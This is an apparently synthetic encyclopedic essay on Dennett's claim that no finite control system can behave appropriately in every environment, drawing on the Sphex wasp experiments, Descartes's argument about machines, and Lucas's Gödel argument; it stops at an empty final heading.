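# Can a finite control system be guaranteed to behave appropriately in every environment?

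## The question and the digger wasp behind it

Whether a finite control system can be guaranteed to behave appropriately in every environment is a question in the philosophy of mind and the theory of machines. It took its present form in 1973, when the American philosopher Daniel Dennett claimed in his essay "Mechanism and Responsibility" that nobody can design a system that is certain to react appropriately under all environmental conditions. One of his examples was a digger wasp, which seems to stock its nest sensibly until somebody moves its prey a few inches. According to the story, the wasp then repeats one part of its routine for as long as the person keeps moving the prey.

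### What the question asks

A control system is anything that turns inputs into behaviour, such as a thermostat, a nervous system or a program that steers a robot. It can be finite in at least three ways. It may have a finite list of responses, as in a phrasebook that pairs each of two hundred questions with an answer. It may have finitely many internal states, such as a turnstile that is either locked or unlocked and turns only after someone inserts a coin. Or it may have a finite program but unlimited memory, like a clerk who does long multiplication from one page of rules and can always get more paper.

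The phrasebook's responses do not depend on earlier input. The turnstile's do, but only to a limited extent. If a machine has *n* internal states, at least two of any *n* + 1 different input histories leave it in the same state, and from then on it responds to both in the same way, even if they call for different behaviour. The clerk can write down the whole history and so is not subject to that limit, though other limits on what a program can work out still apply. Writers on the subject do not always separate the three. Douglas Hofstadter (1982), a cognitive scientist, argued in an article on typeface design that "no finite entity", machine or organism, could ever produce all possible letter "A"s and nothing but "A"s. His claim covers all three kinds of finite system, but a result about one kind may not hold for the others.

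The environment is everything outside the system that determines what it senses and what effects its actions have. For a wasp, this includes the soil, the prey, the parasites that may enter the nest, and any naturalist beside the burrow. A claim that a system behaves well always concerns some set of environments, which we can call the environment class. "Every environment" is the largest possible class. It includes environments that no actual system will ever meet, and environments arranged by someone who knows exactly how the system works.

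Behaviour is appropriate if it serves stated ends in the environment the system is actually in. Without such ends, the word has no meaning. For an animal, they might be the ones in the psychologist Clark Hull's account of adaptive behaviour, which Dennett (1974) quoted in *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*. Hull held that adaptive behaviour succeeds in reducing needs and helping the animal to survive. For a machine, the ends may be whatever its designers wanted. Appropriate behaviour need not be the best possible, but it does have to work on the occasion in question, so a routine that succeeds at ninety-nine nests and fails at the hundredth was not appropriate at the hundredth.

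Let *A*(*s*, *e*) mean that system *s* behaves appropriately in environment *e*. A guarantee for *s* over a class *E* of environments is the claim that *A*(*s*, *e*) holds for every *e* in *E*, including those nobody has tested. A single failure refutes it, however rare the circumstances. Dennett's denial is the claim that for every finite *s* there is some *e* in which *A*(*s*, *e*) fails. That environment may differ from system to system, so his claim is much weaker than the claim that a single environment defeats every system.

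Three obstacles could prevent a guarantee, and they are easy to confuse. The system might fail because it is finite. A finite system might be adequate in principle but too large to build. Or the system might lack information. If two environments look the same to it until it must act, but they require different acts, even an infinite system will get one of them wrong.

### The story as Wooldridge told it

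Dennett took the wasp example from *The Machinery of the Brain* (Wooldridge, 1963), a popular account of brain research with a chapter on the wired-in behaviour of lower animals. Dean Wooldridge was an engineer with no background in the study of insects. He had co-founded an aerospace company in 1953 and turned to science writing about a decade later.

In Wooldridge's telling, the female *Sphex* wasp digs a burrow when it is time to lay her eggs. She finds a cricket, paralyses it with a sting without killing it, drags it into the burrow, lays her eggs beside it, closes the hole and leaves for good. The grubs later feed on the cricket, which has stayed fresh. The wasp follows a fixed routine for bringing the cricket in, though her behaviour looks thoughtful. She leaves it on the threshold, checks inside the burrow, comes out and only then drags it down. If somebody moves the cricket a few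 inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the threshold and inspects the burrow again. If the person moves it again, she does the same again. Wooldridge wrote that she "never thinks of pulling the cricket straight in", and that on one occasion the procedure was repeated forty times with the same result. He added that a computer scientist would find the pattern familiar, since it resembles stored subroutines triggered by certain inputs.

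In *The Sphex story* (2013), the philosopher Fred Keijzer traced how later writers used the passage. Dennett quoted it in 1973 as a case where a mechanical explanation of behaviour displaces one based on beliefs and purposes. He reprinted it in his 1978 collection *Brainstorms*, gave it a prominent place in *Elbow Room* (1984), a book on free will, and was still referring to it in 2003. Hofstadter brought it to a much wider public in his 1982 column in *Scientific American*. Keijzer lists eleven other works on mind and cognition, published between 1988 and 2007, that use the story. One asserts that an experimenter can catch out all *Sphex* wasps in this way.

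Two words came into use along with the story. A tropism, as used here, is a fixed response to a stimulus, whether or not it serves its purpose on that occasion. Biologists also use the word more narrowly, for the way a plant bends towards light. In *Sphex*, Hofstadter coined the second word, "sphexishness", for the wasp's quality. Behaviour is sphexish if it looks reasoned until a changed condition shows it to be a fixed routine. Hofstadter joked that the experimenter may have been the one stuck in a routine. He called the opposite quality "antisphexishness" and proposed that consciousness is simply having it to the highest degree.

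### What the experiments found

The experimenter, whom Wooldridge did not name, was Jean-Henri Fabre, a French naturalist who published the test in 1879. Fabre worked with the yellow-winged *Sphex*, and he did move one wasp's cricket forty times without her changing her tactics. Every other wasp he tried in that colony was just as persistent, and so was the next generation at the same site a year later. He then tested a second colony some distance away, where the first wasp went through the usual routine two or three times, then took the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner and some later. The next day, at a third site, the wasps repeated the routine every time he moved the cricket.

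The first report of the test already contained both results. Fabre treated the repeating wasps as the rule and the others as a gifted minority, and Keijzer points out that he gave no reason for this. The interpretation suited Fabre's opposition to Darwin and his belief that God created each species with fixed instincts. He also had support from other wasps. A locust-hunting *Sphex* behaved as the first colony had, and he later reported in *More Hunting Wasp* that a wasp of another genus, *Tachytes*, went back down alone however often he repeated the experiment.

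George and Elizabeth Peckham, American entomologists who admired Fabre but disagreed with him, ran the test on an American species, *Sphex ichneumonea*, which hunts grasshoppers. They followed one wasp over several days. On the first day of the test, she went through the routine four times, then pulled the grasshopper in without stopping on the fifth. The next day she again gave up the inspection after four removals, and on the last day after seven. The Peckhams credited her with intelligence. That may be generous, because the number of futile rounds did not fall from day to day, as it might have if she had learned something lasting. But their observations do refute the claim that a digger wasp can never stop repeating the routine.

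Wooldridge had access to this result. He did not say where he had found the story, but Keijzer found that Wooldridge's general references included *The Science of Life* (1931), by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, which contains the story in nearly the same words. The same paragraph of that book reports that the Peckhams' wasp dragged her prey straight in after it had been moved away a number of times. Wooldridge left out both this outcome and Fabre's name. Without the name, the story was hard to check for readers who knew computers but not insects.

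Later researchers worked more carefully, marking individual wasps and running systematic trials. In 1941 the Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends reported on *Ammophila*, a related genus that feeds its young on caterpillars. He could make a wasp repeat the routine up to twenty times before she skipped the visit and took the caterpillar in. Walter Teschner confirmed that maximum in 1959, then tested a second species of *Ammophila*, which stopped repeating the routine after three or four rounds. A single wasp of another kind repeated it fifteen times, then came up so fast that she had the caterpillar before Teschner could move it.

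Teschner also noticed that the visit sometimes serves a purpose. Some of these wasps go in head first, turn round inside and come out facing the prey, which is the position they need for dragging it backwards. To skip the visit, they have to find another way to turn. The test also happens naturally on sandy slopes, where caterpillars slide downhill. One wasp there lost her caterpillar six times while she was turning. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle, hauled it above the hole, and braked it with her legs as she turned.

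Jane Brockmann ran the largest trial, a five-year study of the great golden digger wasp, the species the Peckhams had used. She published it in 1985. She tested 31 wasps, moving each one's prey, in random order, to fifteen different places between two and eight centimetres from the hole. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times. Ten broke the routine and took the prey in from one of the new places, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. When she retested fourteen of them, four repeated the visit to the end and five broke the routine. Because the procedure stopped at fifteen, we don't know whether the persistent twelve would have gone on to forty or changed their behaviour at the next trial.

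Brockmann thought the repetition was probably adaptive, since prey can easily get stuck in the burrow if the wasp pulls it in backwards. She also listed six natural reasons why prey might be missing when a wasp comes back up. Keijzer, citing Teschner, adds that parasites are a regular danger at these nests, which would give a wasp some reason to look inside again after any delay. If this is right, the routine serves the wasp well in the environments she usually meets, even though it looks stupid to the person moving the cricket. Whether we call it appropriate depends on the class of environments we consider, and Fabre had added an unusual one.

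Keijzer calls the anecdote questionable. The results have been mixed since the first report, and many wasps stop repeating after a few trials. The wasps also have practical reasons for the visit. The test covers only a very small part of what digger wasps do. Baerends showed that his wasps kept several nests going at once and adjusted the supply of caterpillars to each after a single inspection, sometimes a day later. The evidence supports Keijzer on all these points, but it does not show that the loop is a myth. In Brockmann's trial, 12 of 31 wasps never left it, and Keijzer says that no one who has studied the behaviour would call it either wholly fixed or wholly variable. The simple version is still taught. NC State University's *Case Study* presents Fabre's experiment as a clear illustration of innate behaviour and omits his second colony, although it does say that a closely related species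 is less uniform.

For the philosophical question the wasps matter less than one might expect, because the argument needs only a possible mechanism of this kind, and it is easy to specify one. Give a controller a single bit of memory, which records whether it has just inspected the burrow, and three rules:

- If the prey is away from the entrance, drag it to the entrance and clear the bit.
- If the prey is at the entrance and the bit is clear, go in, look round and set the bit.
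- If the prey is at the entrance and the bit is set, pull it in.

If nobody interferes, this controller stocks its nest every time. If somebody moves the prey during each inspection, the first rule keeps clearing the bit and the third rule never applies, so the loop continues until the person stops. A counter that cancels the inspection after the fourth round would make the controller behave roughly as the Peckhams' wasp did on her first two days. But the controller would then also drag prey into a burrow that a parasite had entered since the last inspection.

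Keijzer's history therefore weakens the anecdote as evidence about insects but does not affect Dennett's claim. Even if every wasp had repeated the routine forty times, the anecdote would not have established that claim, because it describes one mechanism that fails in one environment, while the claim covers every finite mechanism, including those with counters.

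## Dennett's argument that every finite mechanism can be caught out

Dennett made his claim in *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973), an essay on free will. He argues there that people can be responsible for what they do even if a physiologist can explain each of their movements. His opponents held that a mechanical explanation of behaviour displaces any explanation by beliefs and purposes. The wasp seems to support them, since few people still credit her with foresight once they have seen the loop. Dennett concedes that no mechanism can work properly under every condition, but argues that this implies much less than his opponents supposed.

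### A guarantee for some inputs but not for all conditions

Dennett's example of a limited system is a chess computer. It may play chess very well, but it cannot play even draughts or bridge, and it does not respond to input from either game. He then allows, in a passage reprinted in *Brainstorms*, that a designer can in principle guarantee appropriate responses to any limited number of inputs, provided that the "significance" of each input is fixed or varies in only finitely many ways. He denies that anyone can do the same for all environmental conditions.

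The significance of an input is what it means for the system's goals in the environment where it arrives. A red light means "stop" at a road junction and "recording in progress" outside a studio. If each input has a single significance, the designer can write down the right response to each and check the list. Twenty inputs with up to three meanings each give at most sixty cases to check, but the system also needs a way to tell which meaning applies, or a response that suits all of them. Dennett does not state this condition, but the guarantee fails without it. If a red light over a door sometimes means "keep out" and sometimes "come in", and a robot in the corridor has no way to tell which, it will get one of the cases wrong even though there are only two.

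In the case Dennett rules out, unlike the one he allows, both the number of inputs and the range of things an input may mean are unlimited. The number of inputs is the weaker ground for his claim, because a finite system can still be very large, as M. P. Smith objected in *Sphexishness, Epistemic Bounds, and A Priori Psychology* (1986). If Dennett is right, it has to be because no designer can list in advance everything an input might mean.

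### Patching the wasp

Dennett offers a thought experiment because a detailed argument would be too long for the occasion, and he hopes it will establish "at least comprehension, if not conviction". We imagine designing the wasp. We think of a condition that defeats her, add a subroutine that detects it and gets round it, and then think of another. Dennett says "there will always be room for yet one more set of conditions" in which the rigid routine shows. Her behaviour would eventually become so perceptive that nobody would call it a tropism, but the system controlling it would differ from the original only in being more complicated. He concludes that any behaviour controlled by a finite mechanism must, in this sense, be tropistic.

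Dennett does not describe any of the subroutines, but we can try a few on the controller with one bit of memory. The wasp with this controller loops because fetching the cricket clears her memory of the inspection. We also assume that she throws out any parasite she finds during an inspection.

The obvious repair is to let the wasp remember that she has checked the burrow, but this helps in one condition and does harm in another. If we drop the instruction that clears the bit, she checks each burrow only once, so a person who moves the cricket while she is underground delays her only once. But if a parasitic fly slips into the burrow while she is fetching the cricket, she no longer goes back down to throw it out, and she shuts her eggs in with it.

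We then add a timer, so that each inspection stays valid for thirty seconds. If the cricket is a few inches away, the wasp brings it back within ten seconds and takes it straight in. If fetching it takes longer than thirty seconds, she looks again and finds any fly that got in during the delay. But a person can bring back the original loop by moving the cricket a yard each time, so that each trip takes her forty seconds.

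Next we add a rule that the wasp abandons a burrow after inspecting it four times and digs another, so nobody can keep her at one burrow forever. On loose sand, though, prey may slide away several times before it stays put. The digger wasp that got her caterpillar in on the seventh attempt would have abandoned her burrow under this rule.

Finally, we give the wasp a sense of tilt and remove the limit on her repetitions when the ground slopes. She now gives up on flat ground but keeps trying on slopes, so a person who keeps moving her cricket on a slope can hold her there all day.

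This last failure differs in kind from the original loop. In the loop, the wasp had just inspected the burrow and had the information she needed, but the mechanism discarded it. On the slope, she comes up to find the cricket gone, and what she senses is the same whether it slid or somebody took it. She should try again if it slid and leave if somebody will keep taking it, but a larger brain would not help her tell which. Dennett describes every defeating condition as one that exposes the mechanical routine, but this failure comes from a limit on what the wasp can find out.

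Adding a subroutine can make the wasp fail in environments she coped with before, though Dennett writes as if each one adds to what she can cope with. The permanent memory let her cope with environments containing a meddling person but made her fail in some containing a fly, so neither version of the wasp copes with everything the other does. A subroutine adds to her abilities without taking any away only if it runs in the condition it was made for and nowhere else that matters. To detect that condition, it has to rely on some physical sign, such as the time since the last inspection, and that sign may also appear when the condition does not hold.

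### What a run of patches can prove

Dennett claims that for each finite system there is some environment in which it fails. This is easy to confuse with the claim that there is a single environment in which every system fails, which he does not make and which does not follow from his.

Dennett's claim that every finite mechanism fails in some environment, even if it is true, gives us no reason to think that any environment defeats every mechanism. Suppose one wasp never gives up, and another moves to a new burrow after four attempts. On a slope where the cricket stays put at the seventh attempt, the persistent wasp succeeds and the other fails. On a flat site where a tireless naturalist sits by the first burrow and keeps moving the cricket, the results are reversed. A designer who could study the environment first might always be able to build something suitable. The difficulty is for a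 designer who has to build without knowing what the environment will be.

A series of patches does not establish even this much. It shows at most that each wasp in the series fails somewhere, and it does not cover mechanisms that nobody would reach by patching a wasp. It also does not show that the failures will continue. Euclid proved that any finite list of primes leaves some prime out by giving a recipe for finding one. He multiplied the primes on the list together and added one, and every prime factor of the result is missing from the list. Finding a new prime on every attempt so far would not have proved this, since a search can succeed at first and still end, as a search for even primes does after two. Dennett gives no such recipe for finding a condition that defeats a given controller. Each condition that defeated the wasp took a new idea, so a designer who ran out of ideas would not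 know whether the wasp had become invulnerable or whether he had just failed to think of the next condition.

If there were only finitely many environments, and no patch undid an earlier one, the patching would end after at most one patch per environment. The claim that there is always room for another patch therefore requires that new conditions never run out, that some of them can't be patched, or that patches keep interfering with each other. Any of these may be true, but the thought experiment supports them only for the few cases we try.

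Dennett's 1973 discussion does contain one sound argument. Adding a subroutine to a mechanical system produces another mechanical system, so no number of additions will make the wasp non-mechanical. But a mechanical system need not fail. Dennett himself gives the example of a desk calculator that gives 108 as the product of 18 and 6. Its construction allowed no other answer, but the answer is still correct. Similarly, a controller could be tropistic in Dennett's extended sense, with every response worked out mechanically, and still behave appropriately throughout some very wide class of environments. Dennett makes a separate claim that there will always be another situation in which the controller fails. He asserted this in 1973 and said that the major steps of the argument were in his first book.

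### Signals and what they signify

Dennett's *Content and Consciousness* (1969) deals with these matters in its chapters on the evolution of the brain and the ascription of content. The book grew out of his Oxford thesis, *The Mind and the Brain* (1965), which starts from the way a single nerve cell works. The cell adds up its excitatory signals, subtracts the inhibitory ones, and fires if the total reaches a threshold, which might be three. Suppose its inputs come from an upright cluster of receptors in the eye, connected so that the cell fires only when light falls on the left side of the cluster. A neurologist can then say that the cell reports a vertical boundary between light and dark. But the cell itself just fires when the sum is high enough, whatever the cause. Dennett wrote that the brain is "blind" to the conditions that stimulate its receptors, and that there is nothing "C-sharpish"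 about a signal set off by the sound of C sharp.

In the 1969 book, Dennett argues roughly that a brain is useful only if it sorts its signals by what they signify for the animal, such as food or danger. What a signal signifies depends on its connection with things outside the animal, and is not one of the signal's own physical features. So physical facts about the stimulation and the animal's past movements do not by themselves settle which response is appropriate. Dennett's answer is that selection by trial matches signals to responses. Connections arise partly by chance, and those that happen to produce appropriate behaviour last. Natural selection does this over generations, and Dennett proposed that something closely analogous happens inside a single brain as it learns. He recalls in the foreword that the idea struck him when a friend studying medicine drew him some nerve cells. It removed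 the need for what he calls the "middleman", an inner clerk who reads the signals and files them by content.

In an earlier thought experiment, which he recalls in *An Overview of my Work in Philosophy* (2010), Dennett imagined a person locked in the control room of a giant robot. He used it to argue that translating the brain's signals into a code that states what they mean achieves nothing unless this lets the information govern the behaviour of the whole organism. The code would consist of more physical signals, and something would still have to connect them with the right acts.

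The last step of the argument is that selection by trial cannot guarantee appropriate behavior, because it can keep only what has worked in conditions that actually occurred. Suppose that a frog has cells that fire when a small, dark object moves across its field of view. Around its pond such objects are nearly always flies, so a frog that snaps at them will eat well. If somebody flicks a lead pellet past it, the same cells fire and the frog snaps again. A certain pattern of light triggers the snapping, which served the frog because that pattern usually came from flies. In the *Overview* Dennett concludes that a brain will always do what its local mechanical circumstances cause it to do, whatever it ought to do. Evolution can still design brains that do the right thing "with high reliability", but it cannot guarantee that they always will.

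This argument is better than the patching argument because it gives a way to find the next failure, which is to look for a case where the usual sign occurs without the thing it usually goes with. But it does not depend on the system being finite. A machine with infinitely many parts would also respond to the physical features of its signals, so if the pellet and the fly sent it the same signals, it would snap at both. If the signals differ at some point, perhaps because the pellet falls differently, a physical system can respond to the difference, and a finite one can do so if it is large enough. Because selection has never prepared the frog for pellets, success with them would be luck, but the frog could still succeed. The argument therefore establishes a failure only where the available evidence leaves open what is out there and the possibilities call for different acts. In those cases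 the obstacle is a lack of information, although Dennett stated his conclusion about finite mechanisms.

### Semantic engines

In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett restated the argument using terms from the study of language, distinguishing a semantic engine, which would respond to what its inputs mean, from a syntactic engine, which responds only to their form. In passages quoted in the philosopher George Strander's *Tropism and Equivocation* (1988), Dennett says that brains are supposed to be semantic engines but, as physical mechanisms, can only be syntactic ones, because meaning does not lie in the physical features of a stimulus "like some rare ore" that a process could extract. A perfect semantic engine would catch every nuance of meaning and never be sphexish, but Dennett holds that such an engine is physically impossible and that brains can only approximate it. He also appeals to the halting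 problem, a result about the limits of what programs can determine about other programs.

Smith, who worked in the computer science department at Duke University, laid the argument out in five steps:

1. To avoid being sphexish, a system has to respond to semantic features.
2. A physical system can respond only to syntactic features.
3. Syntax does not determine semantics.
4. Human minds are physical systems.
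5. So human minds cannot avoid being sphexish.

Smith doubts that "syntax" and "semantics" keep the same meaning through the first three steps. In step 1, "semantic" means something like "bearing on the evidence" and has no special connection with language. In step 2, "syntactic" seems to mean little more than "physical". Step 3 is a truism about language, partly because the same sentence can mean different things in different contexts, but it is much less obvious when the words have these wider senses. For example, Smith points out that smoke means fire, and seems to do so because of physical features.

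Dennett could answer by defining the two words in advance, with "syntactic" meaning the physical features of the signals that reach a system and "semantic" meaning what those signals indicate about matters relevant to its goals. Step 2 is then the claim that nothing outside affects a system except through the signals it receives. Step 3 is the claim that the same signals can have different causes, which is true, since a theatre's smoke machine makes smoke without fire. With these definitions the argument is coherent, but its conclusion is weaker. It is only that some arrangement of the world could mislead any physical system, at least for a time.

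Smith uses "sphexish" in a stricter sense than Dennett's conclusion needs. For Smith, behaviour is sphexish only if it appears to have reasons behind it but has none, so being misled into acting for poor reasons does not count. Someone who sees stage smoke and runs for the exit has a reason, though a bad one, whereas the wasp on her twentieth inspection has none, if the usual story about her is right. An argument that every physical system is fallible therefore does not show whether people ever act without reasons, as the wasp does.

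Smith also considers a version of the argument that does depend on size. A formal system with finitely many axioms has no more expressions than there are whole numbers. There are more truths than that, because the real numbers outnumber the whole numbers and there are truths about each of them. A mind that was such a system would therefore miss most truths. Smith replies that this matters only if some of the missing truths are significant for the thinker, and if the mind misses them for a reason other than their length or complexity. Otherwise, Smith says, finite creatures need only finite intelligence.

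Smith also does not accept the view, defended by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, that a mind must have blind spots simply because it has some structure of its own. A slate, for example, has a definite size and material. Its size limits how much one can write on it, but does not restrict the subject.

### The dispute with MacIntyre

Dennett made his concession in reply to the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. In an essay on determinism, MacIntyre called behaviour rational if and only if some logically relevant consideration can influence or inhibit it. He reasoned that if giving a man better information is both necessary and sufficient to change his mind, then nothing else, including the state of his glands, can be sufficient on that occasion. He concluded that physiologists might keep discovering why people behave irrationally, but could never show that rational behaviour was causally determined.

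Dennett took the underlying thought to be that causes put a system in a strait-jacket and so rob it of the flexibility that reason needs. He found some truth in this and used the wasp to express it: anything we can explain mechanically, however long the explanation, is tropistic in the extended sense. One might conclude that people, being mechanisms, are not rational, or insist that they are rational and infer that part of the mind is infinite and not mechanical. Smith traces the second inference to Anaxagoras, whom Aristotle credits with arguing that the intellect must be "unmixed with body" because it can think all things.

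Dennett rejects both the conclusion that people have infinite minds and the conclusion that they are not rational. The case for the first requires people to be perfectly rational, but for every stroke of genius someone cites, there are a thousand lapses and blunders. The case for the second gets its force from the word "merely". We call the wasp's behaviour or a knee-jerk "merely" mechanical because the explanation is so short. Dennett asks us to imagine a physiologist handing over twenty volumes of fine print said to contain the design of a man's control system. "Merely" would then have little force, and philosophers who generalise from the knee-jerk to the twenty volumes have let their liking for simple examples mislead them. Dennett concludes only that people are imperfectly rational. Nobody could design them to respond rationally to every contingency, which he calls "hardly an alarming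 or counter-intuitive finding".

Dennett also denies that considerations and causes compete. The words of an argument move the air and the listener's eardrums and change the listener's brain, so the argument is one of the causes of what the listener does. Responsibility depends on whether an input has its effect as information. If somebody creeps up behind a man and yells "Flinch, please!", the man will flinch, but he is not complying with the request, because the noise would have made him flinch whatever the words were.

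On this view, a mechanical explanation and an explanation by reasons can both hold until the system lapses. Someone who assumes that the wasp will act sensibly predicts her behaviour correctly on ordinary days but will never predict the loop, whereas someone who has read her three rules can predict it before anyone touches the cricket. Dennett therefore says that mechanical explanations can overrule explanations by reasons where a system falls short of rationality, but do not displace them elsewhere.

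The twenty volumes are an effective reply to the word "merely", but their length cannot be what makes a system rational. Twenty volumes could describe a hundred thousand unconnected reflexes, or one simple routine carried out by needlessly complicated machinery. Neither would be a good candidate for explanation by reasons. Rationality should depend on how far behaviour changes when something relevant changes, which usually requires a complex mechanism but is not the same as complexity. Strander accepts Dennett's reply as far as it goes, but reads him as measuring rationality by both the number of considerations a system responds to and the complexity of its mechanism. A complex mechanism can respond to few considerations, and only the number of considerations has an obvious connection with reason.

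### "Some" consideration, and rationality by degrees

Strander complains that Dennett answered an argument MacIntyre had not given. He reconstructs Dennett's version in four steps. Whatever we can explain mechanically is tropistic. If a system is tropistic, some relevant considerations do not affect it. If so, it is not rational. And if it is not rational, we cannot apply the intentional stance, which is Dennett's name for predicting what something will do by assuming that it is rational. Dennett rejects the third step, saying that a system can miss some relevant considerations and still be rational to a degree.

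The third link depends on how we read MacIntyre's definition. He said that "some" relevant consideration can influence rational behaviour. Dennett's version needs "some" to mean "every", so that a single blind spot disqualifies a system. Strander thinks "at least one" is the more natural reading. On that reading many systems are rational, some more than others, and MacIntyre's notion looks much like Dennett's own. Strander adds that MacIntyre never mentions tropisms or strait-jackets, and that he begins with the definition of rationality, whereas the argument Dennett attributes to him begins with mechanism.

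According to Strander, MacIntyre's real mistake is to confuse two senses of "determine". Responsiveness to considerations alone determines, by definition, whether behaviour counts as rational. From this, MacIntyre concludes that nothing else causes the behaviour. Strander gives the example of a game in which a roll of two dice is good if it scores more than seven. The score alone determines whether the roll is good, but it does not follow that chance had no part in producing it.

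Strander is probably right about the text, because the definition in the passage Dennett quotes refers only to "some logically relevant consideration", and nothing there requires a rational man to heed every one. If so, Dennett did not need the wasp to answer MacIntyre. This does not affect his claim about guarantees, which concerns what mechanisms can do and does not depend on any definition of "rational".

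On the weak reading of "some", a system is rational if it responds to one relevant consideration, and even the wasp may qualify if she throws out a fly she finds in her burrow. On the strong reading, which a guarantee would require, the system must respond to all relevant considerations, and if Dennett is right, no mechanism does. People fall somewhere in between, which is the result Dennett wants.

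But systems are harder to rank by degree of rationality than Dennett or Strander allows. We can call one system more rational than another if it heeds every consideration the other heeds and some more. The wasp that never gives up and the wasp that moves on after four attempts can't be ranked this way, because each succeeds where the other fails. Counting the environments that favor each wasp won't help if there are infinitely many on both sides. We would have to weight each environment by its importance or frequency, and the ranking of these two wasps would then depend on whether they encounter sandy slopes or naturalists more often.

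## Descartes's argument from the number of parts, and the reply that a finite machine can be large enough

Dennett cited René Descartes when he claimed that every finite mechanism is tropistic. More than three centuries earlier, Descartes had argued that no machine could cope with everything that happens in a human life, because it would need too many parts. We can test Descartes's argument more easily than Dennett's claim, by counting the situations a machine might meet and working out how large it would have to be.

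### Reason as a universal instrument

In Part V of *A Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes compares the human body to a machine made by God. He says that we could not tell a machine with the organs and shape of an ape from a real ape, but that two tests would expose a machine that looked and acted like a person.

One of Descartes's tests is speech. He grants that a machine might ask what we want when touched in one place and cry out that it is hurt when touched in another, but he denies that it could arrange words to reply to whatever people say in its presence, as even the dullest person can. The other test covers actions of every kind. He says a machine might do many things as well as we do, or better, but would fail at others, and that these failures would show it did not act from knowledge.

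Descartes argues that reason is a "universal instrument" that serves on every occasion, while bodily organs need a particular arrangement for each particular action. He concludes that it is "morally impossible" for a machine to contain enough different organs to act in all the occurrences of life as our reason enables us to act.

"Morally impossible" here means "for all practical purposes impossible", as the modern translation that Smith quotes puts it, so Descartes's claim is about size. If life presented only a thousand kinds of occasion, a machine with a thousand suitable arrangements would pass the test, but Descartes thinks the real number is far too large for any machine. If he had thought that there were infinitely many occasions and that each needed its own arrangement, he would have had little reason to soften "impossible", because no finite machine could then succeed even in principle.

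Descartes also asks less of a machine than Dennett does. It has to handle only the occurrences of life, a smaller class than all environmental conditions, and only as well as a reasoning person would, so a machine that failed only where people fail would meet his standard.

Descartes applies the same test to animals. Many of them show more skill than we do in some actions and none in many others. If their skill came from a mind, he argues, they would have more reason than any of us and would surpass us in everything. He concludes that it comes from the arrangement of their organs, just as a clock made of wheels and weights keeps time better than we can. Smith takes this to mean that animal cunning is sphexish and human reason is not. But the inference from uneven skill to the absence of a mind is weak, since people's skills are uneven too, and Descartes does not conclude that a person who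 excels at geometry but cannot cook has no mind.

Descartes then draws the much stronger conclusion that the reasonable soul could "by no means be educed from the power of matter" and that God must create it expressly. He adds that the soul is wholly independent of the body and so does not die with it, and that we naturally judge it to be immortal because nothing else seems able to destroy it. The argument from the number of parts cannot support this conclusion, whatever other grounds he had for it. If a machine fails only because it is too small, a larger one might succeed without a soul. The limits of human craftsmen do not help him either, since on his own account the human body is a machine made by God.

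### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas revived the argument that the mind is not a machine because machines have limits. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) started from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which consist of axioms and fixed rules for deriving further statements from them. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic cannot prove every arithmetical truth.

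The proof shows how to find such a truth. For a given system *S*, we construct a formula *G* which in effect means "this formula cannot be proved in *S*". If *S* proved *G*, then *G* would be false, and *S* would contradict itself. So if *S* is consistent, it does not prove *G*, and so *G* is true.

Lucas argued that every machine corresponds to a formal system. A machine has finitely many components, so it has a definite number of built-in assumptions and types of operation. If we write the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules, whatever the machine can produce as true is a theorem of the system. The machine therefore cannot produce its own Gödel formula as true. A person who follows the proof can see that the formula is true, so Lucas concluded that the person is not that machine.

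If a mechanist adds the missing formula to the machine's axioms, the result is a different machine with a different Gödel formula. The mechanist might then install a procedure that endlessly adds each new Gödel formula, but a finite rule must specify that procedure, so the enlarged system has a Gödel formula too. Lucas therefore has a recipe for finding the next failure, which Dennett's patching thought experiment lacked. The recipe works for a machine of any size, with any amount of memory, as long as the machine follows a finite set of rules.

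The usual reply is that a person must know a system is consistent to see that its Gödel formula is true, because Gödel's proof shows only that the formula is true *if* the system is consistent. If the person is the machine in question, they may be consistent but unable to prove it, since Gödel's second theorem establishes that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. They would then be unable to establish that their own Gödel formula is true. Alternatively, people may be inconsistent machines, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation. In standard logic a contradiction implies every formula, so an inconsistent machine can prove its own Gödel formula.

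Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". He said that we withdraw them when we notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. Withdrawing mistakes shows that people try to be consistent, but not that they succeed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* cites the case of Alfred Kempe, who published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879 that nobody refuted until 1890. Lucas added that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all, but an assumption we need for thinking may still be false.

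The physicist Roger Penrose defended versions of the argument in books of 1989 and 1994. In the later book he supposes that some formal system *F* captures all his powers of reasoning. He claims to know that his reasoning is sound, meaning it leads only to truths. Then *F* is sound, and so is *F′*, which is *F* plus the assumption that *F* captures his reasoning. He can therefore see that the Gödel formula of *F′* is true. But *F′* cannot prove that formula, although on his assumption it should be able to prove everything he can see to be true. He concludes that no formal system captures his reasoning. The philosopher David Chalmers replied that the weak point is the claim to know that one is sound, which he argued leads to a contradiction by itself.

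Even someone sure of being consistent might not be able to use the recipe, because constructing a Gödel formula requires knowing the system's rules. Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that the rules of a human mind may be too complicated for any human to grasp. He thought the argument established only that either no formal system captures all human arithmetic, or one does and we cannot understand its specification. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself claimed only that either the mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable.

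The argument therefore does not show that people are free of the limit, but machines are still subject to it. Any consistent machine that derives arithmetical statements by fixed rules will leave out some truths. Whether this counts as inappropriate behaviour depends on what the machine is for. A machine meant to list every truth of arithmetic fails, but one meant to stock a nest or steer a car may never meet a situation in which its Gödel formula matters.

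D. Boyer objected to Lucas in 1983 that any human mind produces only a finite output, which somebody could program into a machine. Lucas replied that the question is whether a machine can copy a living person, who "can do many different things" and has not yet done them all. He is right that a recording of one life would not specify what a machine should do if events went differently. The mechanist needs a machine that is ready for every way events might go, and so has to count those ways to know how large the machine must be.

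### Counting situations

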